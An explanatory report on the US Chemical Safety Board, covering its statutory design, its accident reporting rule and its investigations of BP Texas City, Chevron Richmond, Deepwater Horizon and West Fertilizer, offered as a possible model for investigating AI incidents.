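# The US Chemical Safety Board as a model for investigating AI incidents

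## How Congress designed the Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or Chemical Safety Board (CSB), is a small federal agency that investigates fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial sites. It publishes their causes and recommends changes, but it cannot set safety standards or fine anyone. People who want an independent investigator for AI incidents (events in which an AI system's behaviour causes harm or, on some definitions, nearly does) look to the CSB because it does similar work at private companies whose technology outsiders struggle to understand. Congress modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US transport accidents.

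Congress created the Board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, and the Board opened in January 1998. The Chemical Safety Board (2025) describes itself in its regulations as an "independent nonregulatory agency". The description is accurate except for a rule on reporting accidents, which the Board took 22 years to write.

### Why Congress kept investigation apart from enforcement

Two federal regulators already dealt with chemical accidents in 1990. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the public and the environment. Both can inspect a site after an accident and penalise a company that broke their rules.

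The Senate committee behind the new Board thought this a poor basis for learning from accidents. Its report, in the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*, argues that an agency that writes the rules will be slow to admit they were too weak. The committee added that investigators who also enforce rules "tend to focus on violations of existing rules as the cause" and neglect contributing factors on which they can take no action. For example, a confusing procedure can kill people even when nobody has broken a rule. The committee therefore wanted an "all cause" inquiry, in which the Board would report every contributing circumstance that somebody could change and leave blame and liability to the courts. Investigators now usually speak of root causes, meaning failures in design, management or regulation without which the accident would probably not have happened, as opposed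 to the last human or mechanical error.

The committee also wanted somebody to push EPA to use its power, granted in the same bill, to write accident-prevention rules. It doubted that EPA would do so unprompted. Congress often handles that problem by writing deadlines and lists into the law, but the committee judged such detail too rigid for a complicated field. It preferred a body of outside experts whose proposals EPA would have to answer in public. The committee expected EPA to carry out most of them promptly, though nothing in the design compels EPA to do so. It was guessing that a regulator would act when an outsider pointed out gaps in its rules.

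### The powers in the statute

The Board's powers come from section 112(r)(6) of the Clean Air Act (42 U.S.C. 7412(r)(6)), which the Chemical Safety Board's *Legislative Authority* reproduces in full.

The President appoints the Board's five members, with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms. Members must have technical standing in fields such as accident reconstruction, safety engineering, toxicology or human factors (the study of how people interact with equipment). The President may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but disagreement with a member's findings is not a listed ground. An early version of the bill let the head of EPA and the Secretary of Labor choose two members each. The Senate committee removed that provision so that the agencies the Board was supposed to criticise would not choose its members. The design depends on presidents filling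 the seats, and only two confirmed members have served since July 2025, according to AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026).

The Board "shall investigate" any accidental release that results in a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage, whether or not the chemical is on a regulator's list. This matters because the lists are incomplete. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, pointed out to the Board that neither OSHA's nor EPA's principal accident-prevention rules covered ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, in 2013. The Board must also investigate some near misses, including releases that could have killed or injured a number of people among the general public but did not. It may also study a hazard before any accident has happened.

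Read literally, the Board's mandate requires far more work than the agency could do. *Chemical Safety Board* (Wood, 1999), testimony from the audit office of Congress, cites officials' estimate that the Board received reports of about 200 incidents each day. The Board therefore chose which incidents to investigate, giving most weight to deaths and some to the chance of a similar accident elsewhere. It also favoured cases that had attracted enough interest to help get its recommendations adopted.

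The Board can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath, subpoena testimony and evidence, and order companies to answer written questions. After showing credentials and a written notice, its staff can enter the site of a qualifying accident, inspect records and equipment, and take samples. Workers and their representatives have a right to take part in inspections. The company holds most of the evidence after an explosion, and regulators had trouble getting it. *National Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Created* (1997), a statement from the Environmental Defense Fund, which had campaigned for the Board, reports that a refinery in Martinez, California, kept EPA officials out after a fatal explosion in January 1997. Even with its legal powers, the Board can wait years for evidence. It sought information from Exxon about hydrofluoric acid at the company's former refinery in Torrance,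 California, the site of a 2015 explosion, and won in a federal appeals court only in 2019.

Companies get some protection in return. A firm can ask the Board to keep a record confidential by showing that publication would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position, but it cannot withhold data on what it released. No part of the Board's conclusions, findings or recommendations may be used as evidence in a suit for damages arising from the accident. The U.S. Senate committee justified this bar on the grounds that companies would cooperate less if their answers could end up in a plaintiff's case, and that the Board may reach its conclusions on weaker proof than a court would accept. The bar covers only what the Board concludes, and the committee told the Board to preserve the physical evidence carefully because litigants might need it. The wording of the bar mentions only damages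 suits, not regulatory penalties or prosecutions, and the statute gives EPA and the Secretary of Labor access to the Board's records.

A separate paragraph of the law protects the Board's independence from other officials. Nobody at EPA, the Department of Labor or any other agency may direct the Board's work, and no agency or court may review its reports. Whenever the Board sends a budget request or a recommendation to the executive branch, it must send Congress a copy at the same time, which makes it difficult for the executive branch to change either without Congress noticing. Wood's testimony gives the example of fiscal year 2000, when Congress could see that the Board had asked for $12.5 million and that the President's budget offered $7.5 million. Congress did require the Board to coordinate with other agencies. The NTSB leads on transport accidents, and an agreement between the Board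 and OSHA (1998) is meant to limit duplicated work.

The last provision is meant to turn the Board's findings into rules. When the Board sends a recommendation to EPA or the Secretary of Labor, the recipient must reply formally in writing within 180 days. The reply must state whether the agency will start a rulemaking or issue orders, and give reasons if the agency rejects all or part of the recommendation. The Senate committee's version set no deadline for the Secretary of Labor, but the final law gives both recipients 180 days. Congress did not require a reply from the companies, trade associations and state agencies that also receive recommendations.

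### Seven years without money

The Board did not operate for its first seven years. President Clinton appointed members in 1994, but Congress had not appropriated any money for the Board. *Chemical safety board* (Crow, 1998), a column in the oil trade press, attributes the delay largely to the Clinton administration, which held that the Board would duplicate the work of EPA and OSHA.

Under the administration's alternative, the two regulators would look for root causes themselves and publish what they found. EPA and OSHA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1996) sets out the terms and supports the Senate committee's worry. OSHA has a legal deadline for issuing citations, so one of its primary goals in the first six months after an accident would be to look for violations. The same people could be looking for both violations and the root cause.

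The joint programme's trial case was an explosion at Napp Technologies, a chemical plant in Lodi, New Jersey, which killed five workers in April 1995. The report came out two and a half years later, in October 1997 (EPA, 1997). By then an independent board had gained support. *America's Industrial Accident Investigators* (Johnson, 2017) credits the Napp deaths, and the pressure that followed from New Jersey's residents, unions and politicians, with finally getting the Board funded. A coalition of 79 environmental, labour and health groups also campaigned for it. Congress appropriated $4 million, and supporters persuaded Clinton not to cancel it with the line-item veto, a power he then had over single items in a spending law. According to Crow, the Chemical Manufacturers Association welcomed the new agency as a better option for timely and independent analysis. It may have helped that the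 coalition had stressed that nobody could use the Board's findings in litigation against manufacturers.

### One investigation from explosion to recommendation

Two days after the Board opened, an explosion at the Sierra Chemical Company in Nevada killed four workers. It became the Board's first case, and Wood's account of it shows how the procedure works.

A lead investigator from the Board's staff directs the work and visits the site. Investigators collect evidence and interview witnesses, and the Board can subpoena anyone who refuses. They also send samples and damaged equipment for testing, which the Senate committee wanted done without spoiling the evidence for later lawsuits. The new agency did not yet have its own investigation procedures, so it followed the Department of Energy's. It also paid the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, $410,000 for technical help and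 a written account of the accident.

Staff then draft a report. The committee suggested that the Board might publish the draft for comment but did not require it. It did insist that the report be a statement of the Board, adopted by majority vote, and not of the staff. The full Board still approves investigation reports, while the chair runs the agency from day to day. An internal order divides up these roles, and under the version that the Chemical Safety Board (2026) adopted in June, members settle disagreements about how to read the order by majority vote.

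The Sierra report took about nine months and appeared in September 1998. The committee had hoped reports would generally take six months, and the Board's business plan assumed the same. By March 1999 the Board had started 11 full investigations and finished two, and it stopped taking new ones for the rest of the fiscal year.

The report made 16 recommendations. Ten went to Sierra and other makers of explosives, three to their trade institute, two to the Department of Defense and one to Nevada's workplace safety enforcers. One recommendation was for manufacturers to explain procedures and chemical hazards in languages their workers understood. Six months later, the recipients had agreed to act on three recommendations and were still considering the other 13. Nevada later wrote recommendations from the case into state law.

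To follow up on such promises, the Board was building a system in 1999 to track each recommendation from issue to closure. Every recommendation now has a public status. According to the website PolicyRisk, the main statuses are open, closed with acceptable action, closed with unacceptable action, and superseded. A closed recommendation may therefore be one that the recipient carried out or one that the Board recorded as a failure, so the total number closed does not show how many were carried out. An acceptable closure is also only the Board's judgement of the response, and does not prove that the change has prevented an accident.

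### The accident reporting rule

The Board has to hear about accidents before it can choose which to investigate, so the 1990 law told it to issue a binding regulation requiring companies to report accidental releases. The Board opened in 1998 but had still not issued one by 2004, when an inspector general urged it to. GAO (2008), the congressional audit office, urged it again. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020), the Board asked for views on four possible approaches in 2009, received 27 comments, and did not propose a rule for another ten years.

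Air Alliance Houston and several other public-interest groups sued the Board in 2017 over its delay in issuing reporting regulations. In *Air Alliance Houston v. U.S. Chemical and Safety Hazard Investigation Board* (2019), Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the groups and gave the Board 12 months to issue the regulations. He called the delay "an egregious abdication of a statutory obligation", as quoted in Akin Gump's *Expect New Chemical Safety Board Reporting Regs By Fall*.

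While writing the rule, the Chemical Safety Board checked how it had been learning of accidents. It had a list of 1,923 incidents from roughly ten years, each involving a death or an injury. The National Response Center, the federal hotline to which companies report many chemical releases under other laws, had sent it matching reports for 253 of them, or 13 per cent. Even in those cases, the Board had usually heard from the news media first. One reason for the low share is that some laws require a call only when the quantity released passes a threshold, although smaller releases can also be fatal.

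The rule, 40 CFR Part 1604, took effect on 23 March 2020. The owner or operator of a site must report, within eight hours, any accidental release that causes a death, an injury requiring admission to hospital, or property damage of at least $1 million. The Board had first proposed a four-hour deadline. The report gives the time and place, a short description, the chemicals involved, any evacuation order and, if known, the numbers of dead and injured and the amount released. A company that has already called the National Response Center can instead send the Board its reference number within 30 minutes of that call. Companies may correct a report within 30 days without penalty. The Board does not enforce the rule itself but refers any failure to report to EPA, which can seek civil or criminal penalties.

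Companies objected that the rule repeated existing duties and would give a small agency more data than it could handle. One coalition observed that the Board sent investigators to only a small fraction of the accidents it already knew about. This was a fair point, because more reports would not give the Board more investigators. But an agency that relies on the press can choose only from the accidents journalists happen to notice, and the 13 per cent figure suggests that this was largely the Board's situation. The Board made a concession to the objectors by dropping a broader definition of serious injury, which they had said would produce thousands of reports a year, and it planned for about 200 a year.

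Some commenters also wanted the rule to define the statute's term "ambient air" as EPA does elsewhere, as outdoor air to which the public has access. That definition would have excluded many deaths inside plants. The drilling company Transocean had already made a similar argument in court to escape the Board's jurisdiction, and lost in 2013. The rule covers air inside and outside a site.

The Board designed the reports to help it decide where to send investigators, and declined to build a broad safety database from them. From July 2022 it released only basic facts, such as the facility, the date and the type of harm, until January 2025, when it began adding a summary and probable cause for selected incidents, as Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board to offer more details on serious chemical releases* reported. The first volume covered 26 incidents with five deaths, 17 serious injuries and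 about $700 million in damage, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Chemical Safety Board Releases First Volume of Incident Reports on Chemical Accidents* (2025). The fourth covered 13 incidents with two deaths but more than $1 billion in damage, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board issues new set of chemical release reports*.

The four volumes cover 94 accidents, many more than the Board could have investigated itself in the time. However, Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Publishes Volume 4 of Their Incident Reports Series* (2026) notes that the companies did the underlying investigations, that the work falls short of the Board's technical standard, and that the summaries contain no recommendations, so readers have to draw their own lessons. The stated causes therefore come from the companies, which have the most to lose from them.

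The raw counts are also hard to interpret. Companies reported 133 events in 2025, according to the trade magazine PCI, well short of the 200 a year the Chemical Safety Board had planned for. Serious accidents may be less common than in the 2010s, or some companies may not be reporting them. The Board revises its database every quarter, partly to add events that companies reported late.

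## Two refinery investigations: BP Texas City and Chevron Richmond

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (2007) called it the worst US industrial accident since 1990. Its investigators spent two years on the case and interviewed 370 people. All five board members voted for the final report.

### How the tower overflowed

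Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. Such a tower heats liquid hydrocarbons to separate the light ones from the heavy ones. Operators pump the liquid in near the middle and draw the heavy part off at the bottom. The written procedure called for about six and a half feet of liquid in the base. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the crew pumped liquid in for more than three hours that morning and drew almost none off.

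The night shift had begun filling the tower at 2.15 a.m. An alarm sounded at 3.09, as expected, because operators habitually filled the tower past the level that triggered it. A second, independent alarm was set a few inches higher, but it didn't sound because its worn parts had jammed. The operator who filled the tower went home early. The logbook entry for his work was "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with" (raff is raffinate, the liquid feed), which gave the day shift little idea how much liquid was already in the system.

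The day shift resumed pumping at 9.51. The crew had misunderstood one another about which storage tanks were full. The operator at the control board believed he should send no heavy product to storage, so he kept the outlet valve shut. A faulty flow reading indicated that some liquid was leaving anyway.

The level gauge measured only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. When the liquid rose above that span, the gauge kept displaying a plausible reading, which fell as the tower filled.

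| Time | Level on the gauge (feet) | Actual level (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 8.95 | 13 |
| 11.16 a.m. | 8.65 | 67 |
| 11.50 a.m. | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12.42 p.m. | 8.0 | 140 |
| 1.04 p.m. | 7.9 | 158 |

The gauge measured the liquid's level by its upward push on a float. Once liquid covered the float completely, the reading depended on the liquid's density, not its height. Technicians had set the gauge for the wrong density, probably because their data sheets were out of date. Heating then made the liquid less dense, so the reading fell.

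The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, and the second alarm's silence seemed to confirm that it had. Nobody could check the level by eye because the viewing glass had been too dirty to read for years. The control system displayed the flow into and out of the unit on different screens and did not calculate the difference.

At about 12.40 the pressure rose. The operators began to worry that nothing was leaving the tower and opened the outlet valve. This at first made things worse, because the hot liquid leaving the base passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The contents of the tower expanded, and at 1.14 they spilled over the top into a pipe that led down to three relief valves. The weight of the liquid in the pipe forced the valves open.

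Over the next six minutes, about 51,900 gallons poured through the valves towards a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch what relief valves release. The drum and its stack could hold 22,800 gallons. The drum was a 1950s design that vented straight into the air, whereas a more modern system would have contained the liquid and burned the vapour in a flare. The drum's only high-level alarm also failed. Some of the liquid drained into the sewer, but thousands of gallons shot out of the stack and evaporated into a flammable cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

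All 15 of the dead were contractors in or near office trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum. They were doing maintenance work on a neighbouring unit and had no part in the start-up. BP had put the trailers there for convenience. Company rules required an analysis of any trailer within 350 feet of a process unit, but nobody on the team reviewing the trailer where 12 people would die knew how to do the analysis. They attached a drawing of the trailer's interior layout instead. Nine more trailers arrived without a review. The blast broke the trailers apart, and the flying pieces probably killed the people inside. BP also skipped a pre-start-up check that would have cleared bystanders from the area.

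### From operator error to root causes

BP's own investigation stressed its staff's mistakes. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reported the investigation's conclusion that failure to follow procedures had led to the overfilling. The crew had ignored the procedure, but the Board's investigators wanted to know why, so they went through computer records of the unit's 19 start-ups over five years. In 15 of the 19, operators had filled the tower beyond the range of the gauge.

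The operators did this because too low a level could cut off the flow of liquid to the furnace and damage it, and their training had not covered the danger of too high a level. Managers had access to the same records but did not review them properly, and every year they certified the outdated procedure as correct. Replacing the crew would not have changed these habits or fixed the broken gauge.

The operator at the control board had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five or six hours a night. He was also running three process units alone, because BP had merged two control jobs in 1999 and later added another unit. The Board concluded that fatigue probably contributed. Lack of sleep could help explain why the crew kept trying to relieve the pressure without asking what was causing it, but the instruments could have misled a rested operator too.

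Years of cost cutting had left the refinery short of staff and in poor repair. Amoco owned the site until it merged with BP, and between them the two companies cut maintenance spending there by 41 per cent from 1992 to 1999. In 1999 BP's chief executive ordered a further cut of at least 25 per cent in cash costs across the merged company. When BP was building a flare for a neighbouring unit in 2002, the engineers asked whether to make the pipe large enough to serve this unit as well. The refinery's management said no, which saved $150,000.

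BP had many warnings before the explosion. The same blowdown system had released flammable material in eight serious incidents since 1994, and the company had investigated few of them. In January 2005 consultants who surveyed the workforce reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". A safety plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". These warnings concerned the same poor equipment, thin staffing and weak training that the Board later found behind the explosion, which makes them more significant than the warnings an investigator with hindsight can find in any large company's files.

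OSHA had also missed chances. In 1992 it cited the refinery because relief valves on another unit discharged to an unsafe place, and it suggested a flare as a remedy, but it withdrew the citation in a settlement two years later. It had designed long, comprehensive inspections for plants that could suffer a catastrophe, but federal inspectors made no planned inspections of this kind at any US refinery between 1995 and the explosion. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations at Texas City and fined BP a record $21 million. OSHA seems unlikely to publish a comparable account of its own neglect, and the Senate committee argued for a separate investigator on these grounds.

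### Why a low injury rate misled BP

BP's managers believed that safety at the Texas City refinery was improving, and its recordable injury rate supported that belief. This rate is the number of work injuries and illnesses in a year for every 100 full-time workers. In 2004 the refinery reported its lowest rate ever, and before the explosion its rate was about a third of the industry average.

The injury rate may well have been accurate, but BP was wrong to treat it as evidence about process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. A company can reduce falls, cuts and minor burns by making people wear harnesses and gloves, even while its alarms fail and its pipes corrode. These failures don't affect the injury rate until something explodes. Explosions are rare enough that even a badly run refinery will get through most years without one, so a good injury record over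 several years is weak evidence that a refinery is safe from them.

The rate also doesn't measure how severe injuries were. OSHA's version leaves out deaths, and BP's version counted a death the same as any other injury. Three workers died at Texas City in 2004, which would add only about 0.1 to the rate in a workforce of about 2,600.

BP had better evidence about process safety at Texas City than the injury rate. Leaks and other losses of containment at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. By the end of 2004 the site had completed only a third of the corrective actions from its process safety investigations. But the injury rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme for managers, which gave 50 per cent of its weight to costs and 10 per cent to safety. One BP vice-president told the Board that senior executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but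 held back because injury rates had improved.

OSHA also relied on injury rates when it chose which sites to inspect, which drew its attention away from refineries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wanted companies and regulators to track measures more directly related to the hazard, such as overdue equipment inspections and the number of leaks. Those measures can also mislead if people care mainly about meeting the target. Staff at Texas City, for example, had signed off start-up checks that nobody had completed.

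### The Baker panel and what changed

In August 2005, less than five months after the explosion and before its final report, the Board issued an urgent recommendation that BP's directors appoint independent experts to examine the company's safety management and safety culture. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine what happens when safety competes with cost or output. BP agreed and chose former Secretary of State James Baker to lead the panel.

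The Baker panel reported in January 2007 that all five of BP's US refineries had significant process safety problems. It also found that BP's board of directors had not ensured that the company managed process safety effectively. The panel did not investigate the causes of the explosion. Through the panel, the Chemical Safety Board had extended a single investigation to four other refineries, without the power to order the review. But BP was under intense scrutiny after 15 deaths, and a company in less trouble might have refused.

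BP checked the 22 blowdown systems at its US refineries, found that 17 handled flammable material, and promised to remove those. It also barred occupied trailers from areas where a blast could reach them. These steps did not end serious accidents at the five refineries the panel had examined. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) connects Texas City with a later fatal fire at one of them, the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

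The American Petroleum Institute (API), the trade association that writes many of the industry's technical standards, had guidance on buildings near process units that set no minimum distance for trailers. At the Board's urging, API warned its members about trailers, and in 2007 it published separate guidance on portable buildings. The Board also asked API to revise its guide to relief systems, which did not cover what would happen if a tower overfilled.

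OSHA started a national programme of refinery inspections. Inspections between 2007 and 2011 took roughly 1,000 inspector hours each, according to *CSB* (2013), an article in the safety trade magazine ISHN. ISHN's *ALARP is needed* reports that OSHA later dropped the programme for lack of resources. The Board had also argued that companies should have to assess the safety effects of mergers, staff cuts and budget cuts, as they already did for changes to equipment. OSHA had not added this requirement to its process safety rule by the time of the next major refinery investigation.

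### The corroded pipe at Richmond

On 6 August 2012 a pipe began to leak at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, near San Francisco. In sulfidation corrosion, sulphur compounds in hot oil react with steel and gradually thin the pipe wall. Silicon in the steel slows this process. The pipe dated from 1976 and contained very little silicon, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB says Chevron's Richmond refinery knew of problems before fire*. The section that failed was only 52 inches long. Silicon content can vary from one length of old pipe to the next, so a measurement in one place may miss a dangerously thin section beside it.

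Chevron understood the hazard. Its central engineering group had a programme for preventing sulfidation failures and had advised refineries to inspect every section of vulnerable pipe, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* notes that Chevron had introduced the programme only as a recommendation. Employees had also proposed replacing the pipe with a more resistant material. Rafael Moure-Eraso, then the Board's chair, said in its *CSB Draft Interim Report on 2012 Chevron Fire* that the company had overlooked this internal advice and earlier accidents.

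When the leak appeared, managers kept the unit running and had workers strip insulation from the pipe. According to Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator, stripping the insulation led to the rupture. Employees had formal authority to stop unsafe work, but the Board found that they were reluctant to use it and that the refinery's culture favoured continuing to operate despite hazardous leaks.

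*Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire Incident Investigation* (2024) describes how a vapour cloud engulfed 19 employees and caught fire two minutes later. Eighteen escaped before it ignited, and firefighting gear protected the other. Smoke spread over the surrounding area, and about 15,000 residents sought medical treatment in the following weeks, according to a memo from the Board's acting general counsel (Messer, 2026, *Board Action Report*). That figure does not show how many people the smoke injured.

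The Board's 2007 report on Texas City praised California and Contra Costa County, where the Richmond refinery is, for inspecting hazardous plants more often than federal OSHA did. But ISHN reports that Cal/OSHA's three planned inspections of the refinery between 2006 and the fire took only 150 hours in total. After the fire, the Board's staff decided that California needed a different kind of regulation.

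### The safety case and the divided vote

A rule that prescribes a specific measure, such as a certain valve or a minimum distance between buildings, is easy to check but covers only the hazards its writers thought of. US process safety rules mostly require activities instead, such as analysing a plant's hazards, and a company can carry these out and still miss a danger. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2017) found that Chevron's hazard analyses considered corrosion only if a participant happened to know about it.

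Under a safety case regime, the operator must argue in writing that it has reduced its plant's risks to as low as reasonably practicable. In British practice, this means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. The plant may not operate until a regulator has examined and accepted the argument. At Richmond, Chevron could turn down its employees' proposal for better piping without persuading anyone outside the company. A safety case would have required it to justify keeping the old pipe.

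The Board's staff proposed this system for California's refineries in December 2013, citing its use in the United Kingdom, Norway and Australia, according to ISHN's *CSB wants big changes in California's refinery industry regulations* (2013). They argued that the problem went well beyond Chevron. Staff reported tracking 125 significant incidents at US refineries in 2012 in their presentation to the public meeting on the proposal, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigation of Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014).

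The industry objected, and Catherine Reheis-Boyd, president of the Western States Petroleum Association, warned that moving too fast could bring complexity and confusion into programmes with a long record of success, according to KQED's *US Chemical Safety Board Delays Decision on Safety Regulations* (2014). The claim of success was hard to accept so soon after the fire. Her concern about complexity was more persuasive, because the value of a safety case depends on the people who examine it.

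That examination takes a lot of inspectors' time. According to the Board's own evidence from 2007, British inspectors spent between 80 and 150 days a year on each refinery. A regulator that had spent only 150 hours at Richmond in about six years could not have judged a detailed safety case properly, and refineries were already producing paperwork that nobody tested. It is also hard to tell from this comparison how much of any British advantage came from the safety case and how much from having far more inspectors. Britain's system also did not prevent serious accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. The staff accepted part of this criticism, since their draft listed a competent and well-funded regulator among the requirements for a better system.

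Two of the Board's three members were not ready to endorse the proposal. At the meeting in Richmond on 15 January 2014, Mark Griffon moved to postpone the vote and Beth Rosenberg supported him, leaving Moure-Eraso in the minority. Rosenberg said, "the goal is to make the report stronger" (Rogers 2014, *Richmond*). Staff told Rogers that members rarely declined a staff report. The disagreement came during a wider conflict over the Board's leadership.

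In November 2014 the Board unanimously approved a revised report. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014) describes the report as asking California to "enhance" its existing process safety rules, whereas the draft had proposed replacing them. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire* (2014) nonetheless reported that the Board had repeated its call for a safety case.

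### What California adopted

California had begun its own reforms without waiting for the Board to agree. Shortly after the January vote, state officials said they could see parts of the safety case in their plans (Thompson, *Parts of 'Safety Case' Will be in State Refinery Reforms*). The new refinery rule, section 5189.1 of the state's industrial safety orders, took effect on 1 October 2017.

Several of California's requirements address what went wrong at Richmond and Texas City. Refineries must review how corrosion and other damage could cause a failure, and must consider safer designs and document their reasons for rejecting them. They must assess their safety culture and the effects of staff cuts, and give workers a way to stop dangerous operations. But California left out the central feature of a safety case, the requirement that a refinery get the regulator to accept an overall argument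 for its safety before operating.

One of the Board's nine recommendations to California's governor and legislature was to collect and publish process safety indicators, the kind of information that BP's executives had neglected in favour of injury rates. On 16 March 2026, more than 11 years after issuing the recommendation, the Board's two members voted to close it as acceptable. Messer explains that refineries must now file a public form each year with state and local agencies, and that Cal/OSHA has added indicators to its audit checklists. The Board had also recommended that the state analyse the figures, identify poor performers and publish the results each year, but the memo gives no evidence that California does this.

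## Why the Board's influence has been limited

BP accepted the Board's investigation of Texas City, and even its call for an outside review. Five years later, another company involved in a BP disaster denied that the Board had any right to investigate.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it for BP, killing eleven workers. Members of Congress asked the Board to investigate, partly because it had already investigated BP at Texas City.

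Transocean, which owned the rig, would not comply with five of the Board's subpoenas. It argued that the Board may investigate only releases from "stationary" sources, and that the rig was a vessel. It also argued that the 1990 law bars the Board from investigating marine oil spills that the NTSB has authority to investigate. The Board cannot enforce its own subpoenas, so the Justice Department had to sue. It won in the district court in 2013 and in the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit in September 2014. The appeals court held that the rig counted as stationary while it kept its position over a well, and that the blowout was not a transport accident within the NTSB's authority.

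The Board published two volumes of its report in June 2014 and two more in April 2016. Its main technical finding concerned the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams on the seabed meant to seal the well in an emergency. One ram has blades that cut the drill pipe and close the hole. An earlier forensic study had found the pipe off-centre and blamed the force of the oil and gas rushing up the well. The Board concluded that the pipe had buckled because the pressure inside it differed from the pressure outside, which can happen even after a crew appears to have shut the well. The blades probably did close on the night of the explosion, but they punctured the buckled pipe instead of cutting it and sealing the well.

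This finding mattered to other rigs, whose preventers could have the same weakness. But the Interior Department had already begun issuing new drilling rules in October 2010, and a presidential commission had reported in January 2011. In April 2016 the department announced its main rule on blowout preventers, which requires them to centre the pipe before cutting it. The Board's 2014 volumes may have helped the case for that requirement, but the earlier study had already pointed towards it. The Board's last two volumes, which dealt with management and regulation, came out the same month as the rule, too late to affect it.

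### West Fertilizer

On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them firefighters and other emergency responders.

This time the Board was in conflict with another federal agency, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which treated the store as a possible crime scene and controlled it for weeks with the state fire marshal. Moure-Eraso, the Board's chair, complained to Congress that they had kept his investigators away from evidence and that their heavy equipment had altered the site beyond recovery. The 1990 law gives the Board a right to enter but not priority over a criminal investigation, whereas the NTSB has priority at most transport accidents.

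The Board's report of January 2016 dealt mainly with why a fire could become an explosion and why so many people were close enough to be killed, and did not determine what started the fire. The company kept the ammonium nitrate in wooden bins in a wooden building without sprinklers, and the town had grown up around it. Firefighters did not know that the fertiliser could explode.

In May 2016 ATF announced that somebody had started the fire deliberately. Critics objected that ATF seemed to have inferred arson by ruling out accidental causes, a method that the standard American guide to fire investigation rejects. By 2023, ten years after the fire, nobody had been charged.

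The dispute makes little difference to the Board's safety lessons, because ammonium nitrate in a wooden bin is just as dangerous in an accidental fire as in a deliberate one. But the dispute gave industry groups a useful argument against new federal rules, since ATF had announced its finding two days before EPA stopped taking comments on them.

### Two regulators that did not have to agree

The Board asked EPA and OSHA to bring fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate under stricter rules. Each agency has to reply to such a recommendation but doesn't have to adopt it. EPA revised its accident-prevention rule in 2017, 2019 and 2024 without adding the chemical to the rule's list of covered substances.

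In 2002 the Board asked OSHA to regulate the hazards of reactive chemicals, which can react violently with one another, or with themselves when they get too hot. The Board had studied 167 serious incidents since 1980, which had killed 108 people, and found that more than half involved chemicals that OSHA's and EPA's process safety rules did not cover. Those rules work largely from lists of individual substances, but the danger of a reaction often depends on what a plant mixes and at what temperature. OSHA did not make the change, and the Board classed its response as unacceptable. In 2007 a runaway reaction at T2 Laboratories in Florida killed four people. After the 2013 explosion in West, Texas, OSHA invited comments on both reactive hazards and ammonium nitrate, but by 2024 it had still not proposed a rule.

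OSHA reasonably objected that a list of chemicals is easy to apply, while a rule covering every dangerous combination would require small firms to do chemistry they may not understand. But firms that don't understand the chemistry are also the most likely to have an accident.

EPA acted on some of the Board's advice, then reversed its position with each change of president. Its January 2017 rule required companies to look for the root causes of serious accidents and near misses, and to hire outside auditors after an accident. Refineries, chemical plants and paper mills also had to study safer technology. The Trump administration tried to delay the rule, citing the ATF finding among its reasons. A federal appeals court struck down the delay in 2018, and in 2019 EPA repealed most of the new duties, arguing that nobody had shown their benefits justified their cost. The Biden administration restored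 and extended many of them in March 2024. In 2026 EPA was moving to roll them back again.

EPA has twice required companies to study safer technology, in 2017 and 2024, but no plant has yet had to comply. The 2017 requirement gave companies until 2021, and EPA repealed it before it took effect. The 2024 requirement gives them until May 2027, and EPA may repeal it too. The Senate committee had expected EPA to act far more promptly.

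### What a closed recommendation proves

The Board's own totals look much better than this history. In September 2026 its *Directory* page showed 1,059 recommendations, with 932 closed and 127 open. Another count on its website, probably later, gives 1,061, with 129 open. On either count, 88 per cent are closed.

That percentage is not a success rate, because rejected recommendations can also count as closed and the headline figures do not list them separately. The open recommendations include some that recipients are still working on and others that recipients have refused or never answered. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board keeps a recommendation open as "unacceptable" when the recipient disagrees but the Board thinks the evidence justifies asking again.

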